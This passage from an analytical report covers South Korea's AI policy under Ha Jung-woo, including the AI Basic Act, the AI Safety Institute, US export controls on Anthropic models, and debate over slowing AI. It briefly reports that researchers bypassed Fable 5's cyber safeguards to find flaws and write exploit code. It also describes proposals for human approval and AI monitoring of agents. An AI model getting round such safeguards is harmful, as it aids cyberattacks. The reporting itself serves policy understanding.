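| Type of AI | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that the service uses AI; label its output; give clear notice when sound, images or video could pass for human work |
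| High-impact AI | Tell users in advance; check before launch whether the system qualifies; explain its results, main criteria and training data; protect users; provide human oversight; keep records; try to assess effects on basic rights |
| Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life; report the results to the science ministry |

The computing threshold, which the ministry set out in its notice for the enforcement decree, comes closest to addressing the dangers that the Naver papers left out. It is very high by Korean standards. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that estimate, HyperCLOVA, with 82 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is nearly 700 times higher.

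Models in the government's current contest would not easily reach the threshold either. If each of a team's 1,000 or so B200 chips did a thousand trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for training, they would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in half a year, a sixth of the threshold. Teams can add their own chips, but for now the rule probably matters most for the largest American and Chinese models. The Act applies to foreign systems that affect Korean users. A foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it has a million daily users there, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services or 1 trillion won in total revenue.

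Fines go up to 30 million won, about 21,000 dollars. Cooley lists three grounds for them: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A company that neglects human oversight of a hiring system would thus face a fine only if it defied a ministry order to fix the problem. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

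The ministry has promised not to impose even these fines during a grace period of at least a year, which will end no earlier than 22 January 2027. During that time it will generally not open investigations either. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* gives the exceptions as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation.

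### Amendments up to December 2026

Parliament passed an amendment on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect, that reorganised the Council and added support for AI specialists. Under its other provisions, in force since 21 July 2026, public bodies should consider buying AI products first, and policymakers must consult people who have difficulty using AI. The ministry's draft rules, described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), extended this group to include jobseekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region.

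Another amendment, which Newspim reported on 13 October 2026, requires government-supported projects that build AI training data to share that data through a public site called AI Hub. These changes mainly promote the use and development of AI.

Members of parliament have also proposed tougher rules. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. All nine were still at an early stage when he wrote.

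On 6 November the Council decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. According to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, defence and national security will get separate legislation because the Act does not cover them.

### An institute that can test but not forbid

The Act also provides a legal basis for the Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened on 27 November 2024. The institute has carried out safety evaluations for the national model contest and helped assess AI systems for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they went into use. It has also studied the safety of AI agents with a research body in Singapore. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, described this work in an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작"*.

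Kim Myung-joo argued for testing in Korea because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a foreign score is not enough. This reasoning also supports the approach of the Naver papers. He wants tests to go well beyond checking answers. For cyberattacks, testers would watch whether an AI system in a simulated environment can find a weakness, get in and reach its target. He also wants people to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money, and wants a second AI system to monitor agents while they work.

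The institute cannot approve or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. A more basic problem is that it has no assured access to new models before release. Its director said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to run a test, and that he hopes to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report on their own risk management, but the institute may be unable to check those models itself.

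The institute has asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies could share. It also plans to open a website where the public can report harm from AI, but not before early 2027. Meanwhile, 80 volunteers have been reporting errors and dangers since 12 November 2026.

### Ha's record on regulation

There is little record of what Ha said about the Act before he left office in April 2026. His 2024 remark that weak competitiveness was the biggest threat suggests his priorities but does not address any particular rule. In a December 2025 interview with The Asia Business Daily, six weeks before the Act took effect, he treated regulation as just one part of the coming action plan. The final plan made "AI regulatory innovation" one of its 12 areas, but it was a collective government document. None of this shows whether Ha thought the Act too strict or too lax.

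Ha was more specific after his return. On 6 November 2026, at the meeting that settled the Council's approach to legislation, he said the Basic Act should be at the centre and ministries should follow a common direction when they write or amend their own laws. He wanted companies to be able to predict the rules and the public to feel safe. A strict law could achieve both aims just as well as a lenient one, so his statement shows a preference for consistency more than for any level of regulation.

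### Too vague or too weak

Companies complain mainly that the Act's duties are unclear. The fullest statements of this view come from Washington rather than from Korean start-ups. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, objected that the Act and the draft decree used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It wanted them to separate the duties of developers, who build a system, from those of deployers, who put it into a service. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, warned that blunt mandates could undermine the Act's strengths.

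The problem could be serious for a small firm, such as a five-person start-up that sells hiring software built on another company's model. Hiring is a listed area, so the start-up may have to explain the system's results and summarise training data it has never seen. Larger companies can pay lawyers to work out which duties fall on which company. In July 2026, six months after the Act took effect, Edaily reported that Korean industry was still asking how to decide what counts as high-impact.

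The government replies that it regulates as little as possible. Besides allowing a grace period, the ministry has published guidelines, and companies can ask it whether a system is high-impact. These measures help, but *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. The grace period gives companies more time but does not clarify their duties. Two of the bills that Ahn describes would do more. One would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. The other would require developers to add machine-readable marks and service providers to add visible labels.

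The opposite criticism is that the Act protects people too little. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act's limits in social security, Yang Seung-yeop (2025) judged that the Act combines European protection of rights with American promotion of industry but favours industry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that the Act does not regulate most AI providers.

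The Act explicitly covers hiring, but not software that assigns tasks to workers. Such software might still fall under the broader wording about judgements that affect a person's rights. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers proposed explicitly adding job placement, task allocation and personnel management. A separate bill would add children and teenagers to the groups the government must protect.

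The government can answer that it will still investigate deaths and serious rights violations during the grace period, and that it can suspend a dangerous service. That covers the worst cases, but the low fines are a real weakness for ordinary breaches. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue, probably less than the cost of complying.

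## Export controls and the debate over slowing AI, from August 2026

Ha was out of government for four months in 2026. President Lee approved Ha's resignation as presidential secretary on 28 April. The next day, the ruling Democratic Party announced him as its candidate for a parliamentary seat in Busan's Buk-gu district. He lost the by-election on 3 June.

Some people in the industry were unhappy to see him go. He had served less than a year, and the foundation model project and a national AI computing centre were unfinished. An official at a cloud company told Digital Today that the decision was "extremely bewildering". Others thought parliament was a sensible next step, because the government's plans needed new laws and a presidential aide had limited power. Ha had made a similar point about presidential secretaries in *AI War 2.0*.

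A week after recruiting Ha, the party recruited Lim Mun-yeong, the Council's standing vice chair, which left two of the most senior AI posts empty. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, counted 100 days without a presidential secretary by 6 August and reported worries that Korea was losing momentum. Ha was still a contender for Lim's old job, despite complaints about a revolving door. He took the job on 31 August and said that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had kept the Council's work going as its other vice chair. The presidential post went to Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament.

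### Eighteen days of export controls

During Ha's absence, the United States restricted foreign access to an AI model for the first time. On 9 June the American company Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

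On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would switch both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. Even so, the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's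 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, while Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations.

Korea received no exemption as an ally, as Shim Ji-hye of the news agency Newsis reported at the time. Her article quotes Bae warning that a country without its own AI will end up depending on someone else. Ha made a similar case on his return.

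When Ha brought up the episode in August, he cited the control on Mythos 5, according to The Korea Times. Few Koreans can have lost access to that model, because few people anywhere had it. The public did lose access to Fable 5, but that included Americans. The episode showed that a government can cut off a leading model overnight, but it did not put Korean companies at a lasting disadvantage. More such restrictions may follow. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

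### The case for a Korean frontier model

Ha expects more export controls because models such as Mythos have become so good at hacking. At his press conference on 31 August, recorded by Choi Hyo-kyung and Ahn Se-jun, he argued that a gap in access to the best AI would become a gap in almost every industry. Korea therefore had to be able to build its own competitive frontier models and keep chasing the leaders, he said, whether through the current contest or some other programme. This reasoning does not rely on the cultural argument he had made at Naver.

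How much a cutoff would hurt depends on how much worse the best available replacement is and how long the cutoff lasts. A Korean shipyard that used the best American model to check its designs would have lost little in June, since Anthropic's older models stayed available and the controls ended after 18 days. If Washington withheld every new model for years, the shipyard would fall further behind with each release. Ha's argument depends on something closer to that second case, which has not happened.

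Ha only briefly addressed the obvious alternative of using a foreign open model. He said that people who think such models are enough will see no need for a Korean frontier model, but that unequal access to intelligence leads to unequal industries. He was therefore assuming that open models are not as good as the best closed ones.

Anthropic's tests partly support this assumption. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same demonstration code. Open models could thus replace Fable 5 for the work that had alarmed Washington. But Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so a downloaded model would not replace it.

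Ha's answer doesn't compare a Korean model with the best foreign open one, though that comparison matters more to the shipyard. The strongest open models are Chinese, and even the science ministry's new frontier programme aims only to bring Korea close to them. Until Korea catches up, a Korean company cut off from American AI would often do better with a downloaded Chinese model than with a domestic one.

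Korea still has good reasons to build its own frontier model. Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights, and the Korean military might not trust a Chinese model however good it is. The strongest argument is that paying for teams that know how to build models is a form of insurance, even while their current models trail. Ha's remarks can be read this way, since he spoke of having the ability to make competitive AI and to keep catching up.

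But this insurance does not cover chips. Korean developers depend heavily on Nvidia, and the United States was restricting chip exports long before it restricted a model. A government willing to withhold Fable 5 could also withhold the chips needed to train a Korean substitute. Chips already in Korea would keep working, but they would become outdated as American companies bought new ones.

### From electricity to use

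Two days after the press conference, Ha told a National Assembly forum on robotics that sovereign AI meant more than training a model on plenty of Korean so that it understood Korean culture. According to Choi Hyo-kyung, he now applied the term to the whole chain from electricity to use, including chips, data centres, cloud services and experience with AI agents in industry. Ha said Korea could not do everything itself, but should build up the parts it could and take the lead in finding foreign partners for the rest.

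This is more realistic than a definition centred on models, since a model is useless without power and chips. It also gives more weight to Korea's strengths. Samsung and SK Hynix make the advanced memory that AI chips need, which Ha counts among the country's main strengths. Memory might also protect Korea's access to foreign models, because American companies would suffer from a dispute with their supplier, but Korea still did not get an exemption in June.

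The new definition is weak because it can describe almost any arrangement. On 11 June, Anthropic was a foreign partner filling a gap, and a day later the gap was open again. A stricter test would measure how long Korea could manage if each partner withdrew. Ha's condition that Korea should take the lead is a step towards such a test, but he did not say how to measure whether Korea is leading.

Ha paired the definition with an economic plan. He calls AI data centres "token factories" because they take in electricity, water and data and produce tokens, which may be text, code or instructions that move a robot. He said Korea would be on its way to becoming an exporter of intelligence if it could supply the tokens that run robots in shipyards and car plants around the world.

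Ha wants Korea to do more than build data centres and rent them to foreign technology companies, because renting alone would leave little of the value in the country. In return for land, power, tax breaks and lighter rules, he would ask operators to use Korean AI chips and servers, hire local people and offer cheap computing to nearby schools and start-ups. He admitted that data centres employ few people. He also wants Korea to have the capacity by 2029, in time to attract demand from America and elsewhere. These aims conflict, because a foreign customer in a hurry may prefer a site with fewer conditions.

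Distance is another problem. Ha compared Korea's undersea cables to an unpaved road with one or two lanes and called for heavy investment in them. More cables would carry more data but would not make it travel much faster. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Los Angeles is roughly 9,600 kilometres from Seoul, so a signal needs about a tenth of a second for the round trip before any computing starts. That delay is acceptable for producing a design or a work plan, but too long for controlling a robot that has to catch a slipping part.

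Ha wants smaller data centres close to Korean industrial parks, because robots need quick responses. For the same reason, a car plant in Alabama would need a data centre nearby. Korea could sell the plant a model to run there, but an American data centre would then produce the tokens.

### Users and first customers

Ha's plan also needs people who will pay for Korean AI. The government's "AI for everyone" (모두의 AI) programme, which is meant to give all residents access to AI services, is partly about fairness. Ha said in his inaugural speech, reported by Ahn Se-jun, that a few companies or social groups should not take all the gains from AI.

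On 8 September he also gave the programme a commercial purpose, calling it the first step towards an AI industry that could survive without state support. People who use AI assistants produce data that developers can use to improve their models. Better models then attract more users, and once enough of them think the service is worth paying for, the government can withdraw its support. Ha told the audience, which included Ahn Se-jun, that this cycle should eventually work abroad too.

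Ha said on 6 October that if the state subsidises people's use of AI applications, part of the money passes to the companies that supply the models, the connecting software and the data centres. According to Kim Dong-won, Ha wanted several firms to compete at each of these levels so that demand did not all go to one.

The cycle could fail at two points. First, training on conversations with an AI assistant requires users to trust the provider with personal information, and Ha had warned Koreans in 2025 about how much DeepSeek collected. Second, people who use a subsidised service may not pay for it, so the number who stay when the subsidy ends will be more informative than the number who sign up. An early sign may come on December 15, when the science ministry will release services built on domestic models, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to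 be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

Ha wants public bodies to be the first buyers of chips and of products aimed at organisations. This can help a good product that is struggling to find its first customer, but it can also keep a poor one on the market. Foreign buyers may give less weight to a sale if the public body was under pressure to buy Korean.

### The seminar on slowing AI

On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies publicly warned that AI might advance beyond human control. The Council responded with a seminar on 1 October about whether to slow development. Park Jong-jin reports that Ha acknowledged in his remarks that progress in AI had increased the risks. But Ha said that the important thing was to find a way for Korea to become a leading country with powerful AI, and that "safe frontier AI capability" was essential.

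Kim Dong-won describes Ha as cautious about slowing Korean work on frontier AI. Ha wanted safeguards and testing to develop alongside that work. He also argued that Korea should have its own voice on safety and rules, and that this required the ability to build AI well and the power to influence others.

At the seminar, Kim Sung-hun, the chief executive of Upstage, said that AI was moving past superintelligence towards systems that improve themselves, and that Korea should acquire this technology first and consider slowing down afterwards. Seo Hyo-bin attributes these words to Kim alone, and no reported statement by Ha goes that far. Upstage is one of the three teams left in the government's contest, so a slowdown would hurt it directly. The order Kim proposes is risky because self-improving systems would be the hardest to slow down later.

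Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that the existing legal categories, high-impact AI and advanced AI defined by computing power, were inadequate for managing the risks of increasingly general and unpredictable frontier models.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate his point. They share one underlying model, so a threshold based on training computation would treat them alike, although one has far weaker safeguards against cyberattacks. The high-impact category depends on where someone uses a system, so an agent that breaks into computers may fall outside it until it attacks a hospital or a power station.

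### Slowing alone and slowing together

Companies and experts at the seminar warned that Korea would lose ground if it slowed down while other countries carried on. That is hard to dispute. If Korean models were a year behind American ones and only Korea stopped for a year, Korea would end up two years behind, and the most dangerous models would arrive just as soon.

In a coordinated slowdown, Korea would still be one year behind if every country stopped for a year, but it could catch up if only the developers of the most advanced models stopped. A country in third place might therefore gain from an agreement that restrained the leaders, at least if it could trust them to keep it. Ha does not discuss this possibility in his reported remarks.

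A defender of his position could reply that nobody knows how to verify compliance with such an agreement, and that a country with skilled developers would be better at detecting violations. This is a reason for Korea to keep expert teams, but it does not require competing at the frontier.

Ha's claim about influence is also only partly right. Governments listen more to a country with technology they need, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models rather than building them, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Korea's institute has no assured access of that kind. At the seminar, Lee Han-ul of the Korean company AIM Intelligence proposed something closer to the British approach, calling for an independent ability in Korea to assess and control models, along with international cooperation. That would probably cost much less than building a frontier model and could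 give Korea influence sooner.

Ha has said little about the dangers that started the debate. In press reports of the seminar and of his main speeches since August, he gives no view on whether AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, or how likely that is. His 2024 slides mentioned loss of control, but as a lesser threat than weak competitiveness. The press reports quote only a few sentences from each event, so the lack of a stated view is weak evidence of what he believes.

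On 31 August, Ha told Choi Hyo-kyung and Ahn Se-jun that the link between AI and national security had become more important since Mythos. The Council is working on a permanent system for reporting and fixing software security flaws, including those that AI finds.

### Partners abroad

Korea did not sign the most relevant international text of the autumn, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which came out of talks in Paris. Nine countries signed it on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies joined them, none of them Korean. The United States and China did not sign either, and the reason for Korea's absence is unclear.

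The text's signatories promise to work on common ways of evaluating frontier models, including for the risk of losing control of them, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to having ways to shut down their models, even during training. The text would not have required Korea to slow down. Ha had urged Korea in 2025 to lead a coalition of middle powers, and he later grouped it with Britain, France, Canada and Singapore, three of which signed.

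Korea had already been active in this area. The declaration cites the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit as part of its groundwork. At the G7 summit on 17 June 2026, when Ha was out of office, President Lee also told leading AI companies that "sharing" and "safety" were tasks for the whole world (Kim Mi-kyung, 2026, *G7 참석 李대통령, 글로벌 AI기업과 업무오찬…'공유·안전' 강조*).

Ha's own diplomacy has been more commercial. On 25 November he met the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea to discuss infrastructure, chips, models and software, as well as safety, cybersecurity and international standards (Lee Gyu-lee, *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*, 2026).

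On 2 December the Council launched a task force on international cooperation, led by Ha. Its first meeting included 14 Council members and seven ministries, among them those for foreign affairs, science and industry. *국가AI전략위, 글로벌 AI 협력 TF 출범…해외시장·기술주권 확보 추진* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) describes plans for a "menu" of what Korea could do with each partner country. AI safety is one of the menu's six fields, along with physical AI, complete AI systems from chips to applications, health, climate and public services. The government would then choose partners for joint research, trials and sales.

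Ha said at the launch that success in AI depended on strategic alliances and markets abroad as well as on ability at home. The plan includes rules on how much Korean technology to disclose and what partners may use it for, to guard against leaks and problems with export controls. Korea's partners would face a milder form of the dependence Ha wants Korea to escape, so they may ask what happens to their access if the Korean government changes its policy. The government intends to propose topics for cooperation at the G20, the OECD, APEC and an AI summit in Geneva, all in 2027.
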